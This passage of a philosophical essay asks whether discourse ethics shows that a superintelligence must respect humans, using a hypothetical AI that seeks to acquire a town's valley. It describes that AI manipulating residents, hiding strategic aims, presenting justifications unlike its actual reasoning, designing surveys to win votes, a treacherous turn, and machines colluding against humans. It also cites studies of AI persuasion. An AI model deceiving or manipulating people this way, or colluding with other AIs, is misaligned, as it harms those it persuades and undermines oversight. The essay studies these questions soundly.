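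Petersen also admits that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of one alloy, shape and size. He says he is playing devil's advocate, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%.

### The Kantian version

Risse (2018), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a Kantian argument that is closer to Apel's. It holds that things have value only because rational beings choose them, so whoever values anything is committed to valuing the capacity to value. Other rational beings have the same capacity in the relevant respect, so a machine that violated theirs in pursuit of its own ends would contradict itself. If Kant is right, Risse says, a superintelligence might be an ethical role model, and might do better than humans, whose moral instincts evolved in small groups. But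 he notes that many able philosophers reject the argument, and that nobody knows how a superintelligence would see the matter.

Many philosophers doubt that this kind of derivation can succeed. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that if a theory of agency is thin enough for everyone to accept, no substantive morality follows from it. Samuel also worries that a duty derived from an agent's relation to itself may only be *about* other people, not owed *to* them. If someone promises herself to smile at strangers and then doesn't, she has broken a promise to herself but hasn't wronged the strangers.

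Discourse ethics has an advantage here because it starts from something that happens between people, and the system owes its reasons to the farmer herself. But it covers only beings who argue. The Kantian conclusion, like Apel's, would be that a ruthless machine contradicts itself. Bostrom could accept either conclusion and still say that such a machine is possible.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

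Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and have no motive to act on them. If it only wants paperclips, it normally has no reason to change its goals to match its moral conclusions, since this would get it fewer paperclips.

An obvious objection is that humans often do revise their final goals. Dung replies that human final goals may be basic biological drives, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems weak, because people go on hunger strike for political causes, and it is a stretch to say that they fundamentally want food. Dung's better reply is that humans and machines may differ, and that training may fix a machine's goals independently of how well it reasons.

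Moral internalism poses a more serious challenge. In its strong form, it is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. If both views are true, and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems to follow that the superintelligence would be motivated to act on them.

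Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists usually allow that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They only say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Likewise, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion that Dung says is not comforting.

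The same reply works against one defence of Apel. According to this defence, serious arguers always keep their commitments, so a system that clears the valley after losing the vote was never arguing seriously. But this only changes how people describe the system, which would still clear the valley.

Dung also appeals to the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers specify, which can be more or less anything. Systems have become very skilled at maximizing senseless rewards, for example by moving in circles indefinitely in a video game. This is some evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in practice. But Dung acknowledges that a superintelligence would need a very wide range of abilities, and that it is unclear whether a system could learn them all from just any reward. Dung also notes that it is harder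 to say what final goal a system would have if developers trained it in some other way.

Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If he is right, developers who build a very capable system will tend to get a morally sensitive one. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, because it is only the claim that a ruthless superintelligence is possible, but it would be much less alarming. Discourse ethics might contribute a hypothesis to a view like Railton's, for instance that systems that learn by arguing with people come to respect them. That is a causal claim, so supporting it would take experiments on such systems, not just an analysis of what arguing presupposes.

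### Why be an arguer?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a different difficulty in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. One of his targets was Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who holds that norms follow from what it is to be an agent. Enoch asks why he should care about being an agent, even if agents must have certain aims. He could instead be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything that agents do but lacks those aims. Similarly, a chess player has to try to checkmate her opponent, or she isn't really playing chess, but that doesn't give her a reason to play chess rather than a similar game with other rules.

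A "shmarguer" is also easy to imagine. It makes statements, answers objections, and corrects its flood figures when the schoolteacher finds a mistake, but it doesn't recognize anybody as an equal. If Apel told it that it wasn't really arguing, it could agree and continue as before.

Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, because anyone who asks why she should be an agent is already looking for reasons to act, as agents do. Apel similarly says that anyone who demands a reason to be an arguer is already arguing. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about its aim. If a jailer made someone play chess every day for life, she might still have no reason to want checkmate.

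The appeal to inescapability has some force against a person who keeps demanding reasons while claiming that reasons mean nothing to her. But it helps Apel less than it helps Korsgaard. Unless thinking is itself a kind of argument, the system could easily stop arguing, leave the town hall and start the bulldozers. It is hard to see how it could take the valley without being an agent of some sort. Most readers of Enoch's paper may doubt that they could become shmagents, but an engineer could try to build one.

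### A system one could try to build

Followers of Apel and Habermas could fall back on the more modest claim that their theory describes a system worth building. Proposals for a Habermasian approach to alignment (the task of giving AI systems goals that fit what people want) suggest something similar. Designers might give a system the final goal of doing only what everyone affected could accept in a free and equal discussion. After the vote, this system would leave the valley alone because doing so serves its final goal.

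The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this. If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, so can this one, but the designers would have to build it in. Armstrong concludes that there are no shortcuts to knowing what an agent will do, and that people have to find out what its goals are.

Designers would face counterparts to Petersen's questions about paperclips, such as whether young children, or people who will live in the valley in a hundred years, count as taking part. They would also have to decide whether the system may predict what the farmer would accept or has to ask her. On Habermas's view, it has to ask. If developers trained the system by rewarding it whenever people agreed with it, it might learn to get their agreement by whatever means worked, much as the game-playing systems learned to collect points without playing the game properly. It is much harder to measure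 whether people felt free to disagree than to count how many agreed.

If the designers succeeded, the mechanism Häggström describes would help the town. A system that wanted to act only on free agreement would judge proposed changes to its goals by that standard, and would normally refuse any that let it ignore the next vote.

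## Could it argue with humans only as a means?

The system in the town hall corrected its flood figures when the schoolteacher found a mistake in them. It may have cared whether the figures were right, or it may have known that people trust a speaker who admits small mistakes, and wanted their trust in order to get the valley. In the second case, it was never trying to use reasons to settle which claims hold, so premise 2 of the argument is false. It gave the town reasons only because reasons move people.

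Writers on AI risk often describe persuasion as a means for an AI to get what it wants. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists social manipulation, including persuasive rhetoric, among the skills that could make an AI powerful. An AI could use it to recruit human supporters or talk its guards into letting it out. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way without cooperating. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI that gets people to work for it by paying or deceiving them.

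Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares were describing how an AI could achieve its goals, not replying to Apel or Habermas. Their point works as a reply only if a system can give people reasons without accepting the norms that Apel and Habermas find in arguing. Habermas knew that people often use reasons to manipulate each other, and he answered this objection.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas starts his answer from the speaker's attitude. Someone who acts strategically considers her attempt to influence others successful if she gets what she wanted from them. In communicative action, people still pursue their own goals, but only if they can coordinate their plans based on a shared view of the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas had drawn an earlier version of this contrast, between "work" and "interaction", when he criticized government by technical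 experts.

Communicative action can be self-interested. When the farmer asks a neighbour to lend her his tractor, she wants the tractor. If he says that he needs it for the hay, she acts communicatively if she treats this as a reason that bears on what she should do, and strategically if she treats it as an obstacle to get round. Strategic action can happen without lies, as when two people haggle over a horse and each knows what the other is doing. The difficult case is concealed strategic action, in which a speaker only appears to be seeking agreement based on good reasons.

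Critics have objected that communicative action is only a special case of acting for success, because seeking agreement is also a way of pursuing a goal. Agreement is a goal, but the two kinds of action still differ. Suppose the system could win the vote more easily with a false flood map that nobody would ever check. Using the map would achieve its goal if it only wanted the vote, but not if it wanted the town to agree for good reasons. But this makes the difference between the two kinds of action a difference in goals, and on Bostrom's view a very intelligent system could have either goal.

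Apel makes much the same distinction. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, he points out that members of a mafia can reach a rational agreement about how to run the drugs trade undisturbed. The agreement suits all its parties at other people's expense. Offers and threats help bring about such agreements, and a party who signs out of calculated self-interest keeps what Apel calls a "criminal reservation", meaning that he will break the contract if he can gain by it and expects no punishment. If the system bought enough votes upstream to outvote the lower farms, it would have an agreement of this sort.

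Habermas thought that speakers can normally tell from the inside whether they are trying to reach an understanding with someone or only to influence that person. The farmer may be able to tell this about her own motives, but that doesn't help her judge the system's motives.

### Is insincere speech parasitic?

Habermas argues that manipulation depends on sincere speech. He builds on the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning, from what he brings about *by* saying it, such as frightening somebody. When the system tells the farmer that the river will flood her land, it warns her, and the warning succeeds if she understands it and accepts it as true. If she then panics and sells, that is a further effect, and someone else might respond differently to the same warning.

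The system can openly warn the farmer about the river, but it probably can't tell him that it wants to frighten him into selling, because saying so tends to spoil the effect. For the hidden aim to succeed, the farmer has to take the words as an ordinary warning from a speaker who means it. Habermas concludes that people's original use of language is to reach understanding, and that manipulative uses are "parasitic" on it.

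An experiment on chatbots bears on part of this claim, although the researchers didn't design it with Habermas in mind. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign promoting that policy. The researchers instructed the bot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no notice about the bot, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the bot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Support for the policy, on a 100-point scale, rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label alone probably made no difference because almost everyone had noticed that they were talking to a chatbot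 anyway.

Hiding the strategy therefore accounted for about half of the effect, which is roughly what Habermas would expect. But the other half remained, since people who had just read that the bot had been told to win them over and to conceal this still moved by six points. This is probably because a fact can be a good reason to change one's mind whoever mentions it. A juror, for example, can learn from a barrister who is paid to argue one side. Habermas could fairly reply that the participants still assumed the bot's facts were true, since it was instructed to hide its purpose and not to lie. That reply suggests, though, that persuasion depends mostly on trust in the speaker's facts, and a speaker could deserve that trust while caring only about the vote.

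Even if every manipulator depends on sincere speech, this doesn't tell us much about the system. Forging train tickets is worthwhile only because most tickets are genuine, so a successful forger depends on many honest passengers but needn't be one of them. Likewise, the system's insincere speeches may require a world in which most speakers mean what they say, but the farmer, the schoolteacher and their neighbours already provide one.

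A follower of Habermas could complain that the system is a free rider, like the forger, because it benefits from a practice it does nothing to sustain. This seems true, and is a reason to disapprove of the system. To show that the system is also inconsistent, we would need a principle such as "Don't exempt yourself from rules you rely on others to follow". That is a moral principle, and rather close to the one Apel and Habermas were trying to derive.

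The system might have a selfish reason to protect people's trust. If it talked to millions of people and lied to most of them, they would eventually stop believing it, and it could no longer persuade them. So it has some reason to lie rarely, or only when nobody is likely to find out.

### Could a talking machine be purely strategic?

Apel makes a stronger claim, about every speaker and not just most of them. In the essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr reprinted, he holds that people, because they use language, can never deal with each other by strategy alone. He is arguing against Hobbes, who imagined people in a state of nature dealing with each other only by calculation. Apel thinks nobody capable of thought could be in that position. To think that something is true is to claim that it holds for other people too, and to do so in words whose meaning one shares with them. So even a lifelong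 manipulator must, somewhere in his thinking, relate to others as people with whom he shares meaning and truth.

Apel wrote this about humans, but his reason concerns what thinking requires, so it should apply to anything that thinks in a shared language. If his argument rested only on how children learn to talk, from adults who mostly mean what they say, it might not apply to a machine that learned from text.

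In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Paolo Monti (2026) applies Habermas's theory to present-day chatbots and concludes that they don't raise validity claims of their own. On that theory, a claim to truth depends on the speaker's relation to the objective world, a claim to moral rightness on relations with others in a shared social world, and a claim to sincerity on an inner life. Monti thinks chatbots have none of these. Their sentences derive statistically from texts in which human authors did raise such claims. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform communication without being communicative agents.

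If Monti is right, a chatbot's speech is about as purely parasitic as speech can be. His conclusion would also weaken the argument about the valley at a second point, premise 3, which says that whoever argues seriously raises validity claims. But some of his reasons may not hold for a superintelligence. The system in the town hall could have gauges in the river and revise its forecast when their readings differ from it, which looks like a relation to the objective world. The town could also test the system's sincerity to some extent by comparing its stated intentions with its actions. It is less clear how the system could share a social world with the farmer, and that is probably the relation that matters most for respect.

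Even if Apel's claim applies to the system, so that its relationship with the townspeople is never purely strategic, that relationship could still be almost entirely strategic. The system would have to use the word "cemetery" as the townspeople use it and accept that if its forecast is true, it is true for them as well, but it could do both while wanting nothing from them except their land.

Apel allows for a good deal of strategic behaviour. He says that nearly everyone, like a responsible politician, looks after something that others might threaten, such as a family or a state, and can't assume that opponents will follow the norms of discourse. He accepts that such people have to act strategically, but he thinks they are still obliged to work towards closing the gap between reality and the ideal. A system could easily use the same argument to excuse its behaviour in the valley, by pointing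 to opponents it couldn't rely on.

### What counts as arguing?

A defender of discourse ethics has to say what "arguing" means. Apel's case is strongest if it means sincere arguing, in which the speaker wants to know whether a claim survives the listener's objections. But the system may never argue in this sense, however many public meetings it holds, and Enoch's objection suggests that it need not care if someone tells it that it isn't really arguing. If "arguing" means any exchange of reasons, the system certainly argues, but so do advertisers and press officers, and it is hard to see why exchanging reasons should by itself commit them to treating anyone as an equal.

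A strategic speaker can also easily avoid performative contradictions. If the system thinks that the town's judgement counts for nothing, it has good reason not to say so. Apel might answer that it still contradicts itself in private, but in private it doesn't claim to be submitting its reasons to the town's judgement.

The townspeople couldn't settle the matter by studying the system's arguments, because the argument a speaker presents may not be the one that led to the decision. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine AI models 200 morally ambiguous dilemmas. They compared each model's reasoning before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards, using one of the nine models to classify both by type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. They excluded one model from this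 comparison because its developer encrypts its reasoning. For each of the other eight, the two types differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

This isn't evidence of deceit, because a text can contain several arguments and the classifier may have picked out a different one each time. For two of the models, the researchers had only the developer's summary of the reasoning, which may be inaccurate. Still, nobody had asked these models to persuade anyone, and a system that wanted the valley would have more reason to present an argument it hadn't used in its reasoning.

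Apel's followers have a better answer, which is that commitments don't depend on private intentions. A man who promises to repay a loan with his fingers crossed has still made a promise. In the same way, someone who presents himself as offering reasons for others to judge takes on the same commitments as a sincere speaker. The system presented itself this way for weeks. If the farmer tells it, "You asked for our agreement, so you accepted that it mattered," it can't escape that commitment by revealing that it was insincere.

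This is probably the best defence available, because it doesn't depend on what is going on inside the machine. It gives the farmer a legitimate complaint and something to hold the system to. But it relies on the morality of promising. A promise made with crossed fingers is still binding because people are entitled to rely on what others lead them to believe, and a moral sceptic would ask where that entitlement comes from. The defence also exposes only a mild inconsistency, common to all liars, between what the system says in public and what it plans in private. The system's own beliefs could still be consistent, including its belief that the farmer wrongly thinks her vote counts.

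Another possible defence is that the system may argue sincerely in its own thinking. Anything good at forecasting floods has to check whether its forecasts survive objections. Apel says that even a person who only raises a relevant question is already arguing seriously. So the system might have to argue seriously when it checks its own figures, even if it never does so in the town hall.

If thinking is a kind of argument, this seems plausible. The system would then be committed to taking a good objection seriously, whoever raised it, when working out what is true. But it could still mislead people about what it had concluded, just as a company can keep honest accounts for its directors and show different ones to the tax office. It could conclude that the lower farms are safe for a century and then tell the farmer whatever will get her to sell.

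### Honest persuasion

A defender could argue instead that the system may treat the townspeople as judges if it tells the truth and hides nothing about its evidence. An example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, makes this doubtful. In it, a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. The example's numbers apply equally well to the valley.

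Suppose the townspeople think there is a 30% chance that the river will flood the lower farms, and would sell the valley if they thought the chance was at least 50%. The system wants them to sell whether or not the river will flood. It can commission one survey of the river, but it must publish the design beforehand and report the result truthfully. If it commissions no survey, the town won't sell. A perfect survey would lead the town to sell only when a flood is coming, which is 30% of the time.

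The system can do better with a worse survey. It chooses one that always reports "flood" if a flood is coming, and also reports "flood" with probability 3/7 if no flood is coming. The chance of that report is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

When the townspeople hear it, they work out the chance that a flood is really coming:

0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

This is just enough for them to sell, so they sell 60% of the time, although everyone knows that the chance of a flood is only 30%. No survey could do better for the system, because the townspeople's estimates, averaged over the possible reports, must equal the 30% they started with. Their estimates therefore can't reach 50% more than 60% of the time.

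With 1,000 such towns, the results would on average be as follows.

| | Survey reports "flood", town sells | Survey reports "no flood", town stays |
|---|---|---|
| Flood coming (300 towns) | 300 | 0 |
| No flood coming (700 towns) | 300 | 400 |

Half of the towns that sell do so when no flood is coming. The right decision is to sell if a flood is coming and to stay if it isn't, and 700 towns get it right. But 700 would also have got it right if nobody had done a survey and every town had stayed. The townspeople's threshold of 50% implies that they regard selling needlessly and staying through a flood as equally bad, so by their own standards they have gained nothing from the survey, while the system has acquired 600 valleys instead of none.

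The system chose the evidence for its effect on the townspeople's vote, not to help them decide well. This is strategic action in Habermas's sense, even though the system acted openly, nobody lied to the townspeople, and they drew the correct conclusion from what they heard.

Habermas could object that his rules allow everyone to question any assertion, so the schoolteacher could ask why the survey gives so many false alarms and call for a better one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the teacher can't get one, because only the speaker chooses what to investigate. If equal standing in argument includes an equal say over what to find out, the survey violates the symmetry norms even though every statement about it is true. In that case, a system's honesty about its evidence doesn't prove that it has accepted those norms.

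### How persuasive AI systems already are

AI systems can already persuade people of positions that someone else chose for the AI to defend. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 100-point scale, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Conversations on these policies typically lasted about 14 minutes.

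The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back and trained against the AI that had beaten them, it was still 4.1 points ahead. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

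The researchers then had an AI model compete with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the average shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations, whether from AI or humans. This fading would help the town somewhat if it could vote again next year, but the system only needs people to stay persuaded until the first vote.

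Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up. So listeners may be less likely to catch a manipulator than the parasitism claim suggests.

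These results also raise a problem for the symmetry norms. Everyone in the town hall may have the same right to speak, but the schoolteacher can't check claims as fast as the system makes them, and a rule against silencing him doesn't help him keep up.

In communicative action, the farmer signs the contract because she has come to agree, but a system acting strategically might get her signature without convincing her. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues found that talking to an AI could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that changed people's attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed their behaviour most.

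The experiments are evidence of what AI models can do, but not of what a model would try to achieve if left to itself, because the researchers told the models what to argue for. We also can't assume that a system has a motive whenever it influences someone. In the voice conversations described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), language models shifted people's opinions even when they had no explicit instructions to persuade.

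To find out whether the system in the town hall argues sincerely, the townspeople would need a sound objection that it could accept only by giving up something important to it. It gave up very little when it corrected a flood figure. If the man whose parents are buried in the cemetery gave it a good reason to withdraw its request, it would lose the valley by accepting that reason. But if it knew the next town was watching, it might give up this valley to make another easier to get.

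## Would it need to argue with humans at all?

Suppose the system had never come to the town hall. It works out that the valley suits its purposes, and one morning the farmer finds bulldozers at her gate. It hasn't asked for her agreement or given her a reason, so it hasn't been insincere with her. Premise 1, that the superintelligence argues with people, is then false, and the norms that Apel and Habermas find in arguing don't seem to apply.

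Writers on AI risk often have a machine like this in mind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI so sure that humans can't interfere with it that it doesn't bother to attack them. People die because it covers the places where they live with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities. Yudkowsky had already written in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms it can use for something else. Neither was replying to discourse ethics, but the machines they describe have about as much reason to argue with people as a builder has to argue with the moles under a building site.

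A system that had started arguing could also stop. J (2024) points out in *Habermas and rationality*, an online forum thread on Habermas, that there is presumably no contradiction in walking away from a discussion. If the system told the town on Tuesday that it had heard enough, this would be rude after Monday's long meeting, but not inconsistent.

Habermas thinks that nobody can stay out of conversation for long, while Apel thinks that staying out makes no difference, because anyone who thinks is already arguing.

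### The sceptic who walks away

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, Habermas considers a sceptic who refuses to argue because he has noticed that philosophers will turn any argument he offers against him. The sceptic watches them debate as an anthropologist might watch the baffling rituals of a foreign tribe. Habermas admits that he can't charge this sceptic with a performative contradiction, since the sceptic asserts nothing.

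But the sceptic still asks his neighbours to turn their music down and explains to his daughter why he was late. Each time, he makes claims that other people can question, and he accepts or rejects theirs. Habermas thinks that the sceptic can refuse to discuss morality but can't avoid this everyday communicative action. He can act strategically sometimes, but Habermas expects that always doing so would isolate him and eventually lead to mental illness or suicide.

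This prediction rests on an account of how people become persons. A child learns who she is because others speak to her, answer her and hold her responsible for what she does. She grows into relationships and a culture that people maintain by talking to each other, and she still relies on them as an adult. Someone who withdrew from those relationships and that culture would damage what made her a person with plans of her own.

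Habermas's account is plausible for humans, though perhaps exaggerated. Some hermits seem to have managed well enough, although Habermas could reply that they grew up among other people and that many of them talk to God. A more serious problem is that even if people need someone to talk to in order to stay sane, they can choose whom. A slave-owner could be frank and affectionate with his family and friends, and suffer none of the damage Habermas describes, while treating the people he owned as property.

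### A machine without a childhood

The system in the valley became capable of planning without parents to raise it. Habermas's warning about isolation concerns human psychology, and we have no reason to assume it holds for machines. If the system ran for a year in an empty building, it might well end the year with the same abilities and goals it had at the start.

Apel also sometimes refers to upbringing. Kettner (2017), in *Nach den Nachrufen. Zum Gedenken an Karl-Otto Apel*, quotes a 1973 passage in which Apel says that anyone who argues presupposes both the ideal community and a real one, which they have joined through socialization. A machine has probably not joined a community in this sense.

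The hardest case is a system that learned from human language. Its training texts would contain many sentences in which people ask each other for reasons, so it would have got many of its concepts from communicative action, as the sceptic did. It might also have picked up habits such as apologizing and explaining itself. But Habermas's reply requires the system to keep depending on conversation, and it could have learned its concepts from people without needing to keep talking to them, just as someone can learn Latin without falling ill for lack of Romans to talk to.

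The system's command of language might deteriorate without fresh examples. That would give it a reason to keep people talking, but they could talk to each other while it listened. Designers might try to build a system that could no longer function once people stopped answering it. Habermas's reply would apply to that system, but it doesn't apply to a system just because the system is intelligent.

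### Is thinking already arguing?

Apel (1978), in *Transcendental Semiotics and the Paradigms of First Philosophy*, also gives a reply that doesn't depend on anyone's childhood. He argues that even solitary thought, which Plato called the soul's voiceless dialogue with itself, has to share the structure of public argument. He starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of a sign as something that stands *to somebody* for something. Using the word "flood" as a sign therefore involves the word, the floods it stands for, and someone who interprets it.

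So when the system silently concludes that the river will flood, it uses signs that others could interpret. According to Apel, it also makes a claim that "any virtual member of an unlimited community of argumentation" could confirm or contest. Kettner stresses that this point is about what validity means, not about psychology, so it doesn't matter whether the thinker imagines an audience.

Apel defends the view by arguing that an objection to it undermines itself. Someone might object that we can never set aside our particular biographies and social backgrounds when we make judgements. Apel replies that the objection uses "we" both to describe individuals with biographies and to make a claim meant to hold for everybody. In making that claim, the objector sets his own biography aside. The system would run into a similar problem if it thought, "All my conclusions are mere products of my training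 data", because it would be treating that conclusion as more than a product of its training data.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on private language, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), give Apel some support. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else could know about. The man has nothing to check his use of "S" against, so he can't tell whether he is using it correctly or only seems to be. If Wittgenstein is right, a machine couldn't think in signs that nobody else could possibly understand.

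This shows at most that others must be *able* to understand the signs. Alone on his island, Robinson Crusoe could keep a diary in English, and he could probably invent a code for it too. Some of Wittgenstein's readers, following Saul Kripke, think that using a sign correctly depends on agreement with an actual community, but even they can say that Crusoe uses his signs as other people would. A superintelligence could think in its own code as long as somebody could in principle learn it.

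Even if Apel is right that the silent system makes claims that hold for everyone, it doesn't follow that the system has to address them to everyone. A mathematician who proves a theorem and puts the proof in a drawer believes that it holds for every possible reader, and that anyone who found a gap in it would have refuted her. But she has no duty to show it to anyone. In the same way, the system could accept that the farmer might have a good objection to its flood forecast, and still send the bulldozers before she had a chance to make it. The farmer would still be a virtual member of the community of argument, but that membership wouldn't protect her farm.

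Apel could answer that if a thinker cares whether a claim is true, somebody has to try to refute it at some point. It then matters who has to do this.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

Peirce argued in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878) that a person can't even reason well about probabilities if he cares only about himself. He defines the probability of a kind of inference as the proportion of cases in which it leads to a true conclusion, so a single case has no probability. He then imagines a man who has to draw one card from either of two packs. One contains 25 red cards and one black, and the other contains 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one everlasting misery.

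He should obviously choose the pack with more red cards. But it is hard to say why if he will only draw once, since the success rate of 25 in 26 describes a long series of draws that he won't make. If he draws the black card, he can console himself that he followed reason, but Peirce thinks this would only show that his reason was worthless. A lifetime of choices differs from this one only in degree, because a mortal makes a finite number of inferences and can't be certain that his luck will average out.

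Peirce thinks the only solution is that a logical person must care about more than his own fate. If the man cares equally about everyone who might face such a choice, he has a reason to pick the pack that gives most of them a red card. Peirce concludes that "logic is rooted in the social principle". He says the community must be unlimited, extending to all races of beings with whom we can come into intellectual relation, directly or indirectly. A superintelligence and the farmer would both belong to it.

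This need not help the farmer. Peirce does say that anyone who wouldn't sacrifice his own soul to save the whole world is illogical, but he goes on to require much less. A logical person needn't be capable of such heroism. He only has to recognize that it is possible, and to count his own inferences as valid so far as a hero would accept them. The man with the cards can therefore choose the pack that a hero would choose, but do so for the sake of his own soul. Similarly, the system could reason about floods exactly as a hero would without giving up anything for the farmer.

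Peirce's reason also weakens as the number of inferences grows. If someone draws from the red pack *n* times, replacing the card each time, the share of red cards will typically differ from 25/26 by about

√(25/26 × 1/26) ÷ √*n* ≈ 0.19 ÷ √*n*.

This is about two percentage points for a person who draws 100 times, and about 0.02 points for a machine that draws a million times. So small a doubt hardly gives the machine a reason to identify its interests with everyone else's, though Peirce could insist that a million is still finite.

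But making many inferences doesn't help with a decision that could end the series. Peirce observes that a run of bad luck ruins every gambler who plays for long enough, and he says the same about insurance companies. If the system had to make one move that would either secure its future or get it destroyed, it would be in the same position as the man with the cards, however many forecasts it had made before.

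Even then, it could do without Peirce's community by treating a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, which Peirce rejected, a single draw can have a probability. The man should choose the red pack because he should be about 96% confident of drawing a red card from it, whatever happens to anybody else.

### Who could check the system's reasoning?

A better reason for a system to want other reasoners is that its own inferences may all share the same error. If its flood model relies on a faulty soil map, a million forecasts will repeat the map's error. To find it, the system needs a check that doesn't depend on that map.

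Let us say that the system's model correctly answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions about floods, and that the schoolteacher, who works from old parish records, does equally well. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. When they give the same answer, the chance that it is correct is

0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

If a copy of the system takes the schoolteacher's place, running the same model on the same data, it gives the same answer every time. Its agreement therefore leaves the chance that the answer is correct at 90%. Wittgenstein compares this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

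So exact copies of the system couldn't check its work, but an AI with a different design and different data might, and so might a few more gauges in the river. The calculation doesn't require the checker to be a person, let alone an equal. The schoolteacher is useful in it only for his parish records, which the system could scan without ever talking to him.

The system could also argue with itself. Kettner says that argument requires someone to make a claim, someone to answer it, and someone who can report the exchange to others, but that any competent thinker can take each role in turn, at least virtually. A superintelligence could probably raise better objections to its own forecast than the town would. It still couldn't raise an objection that had never occurred to it, so it has some reason to listen to others, though this doesn't give it a reason to let them vote on the valley.

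Other people are harder to do without when the question is whether a norm is right. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, again denies that a person could settle this privately. A gauge can replace the schoolteacher on the question of floods, but it can't supply the farmer's perspective on losing the farm. If the system asked whether taking the valley would be right, in Habermas's sense of "right", it would have to hear from the farmer.

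A superintelligence could plan an entire construction project that involves demolishing people's houses without asking whether the project is morally right. It would need beliefs about diesel, concrete and the height of the river in spring, which involve claims to truth but not to moral rightness. Apel could say that it must at least accept norms of good reasoning, such as the norm against ignoring evidence. That seems correct, but the system could follow that norm carefully and still demolish the houses.

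### Agreements between machines

In Benhabib and Dallmayr, Apel treats humanity as the form in which we know the unlimited community of communication. When he wrote, nobody had met any other arguers. Suppose there are a dozen AI systems, different enough to correct one another's mistakes. They argue sincerely, let each member speak and object, and decide after long discussion how to divide the valleys among themselves, with no humans present. If machines needed company in the way Habermas thinks people do, these systems would get it from one another.

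Apel illustrates what is wrong with such a settlement using the example of a mafia that agrees on how to run the drugs trade. He uses it against the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who thought that parties could justify norms well enough by agreeing on a common goal and then on rules that served it. Apel mentions states negotiating whaling quotas as a case that fits Lübbe's view. He objects that such a procedure allows two parties to settle their conflict at the expense of a third, and even recommends it if that works. An ethical principle would forbid this, because it takes account of the interests of everyone concerned. By Apel's standard, the machines would wrong the farmer however fairly they had treated one another.

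It is less clear that the machines accept this standard just by arguing, though part of it seems to be built into argument. Kettner understands the unlimited community less as a set of people than as a relation between arguers that is always open to further critics. The machines would therefore go against their own practice if they refused in principle to consider human criticism.

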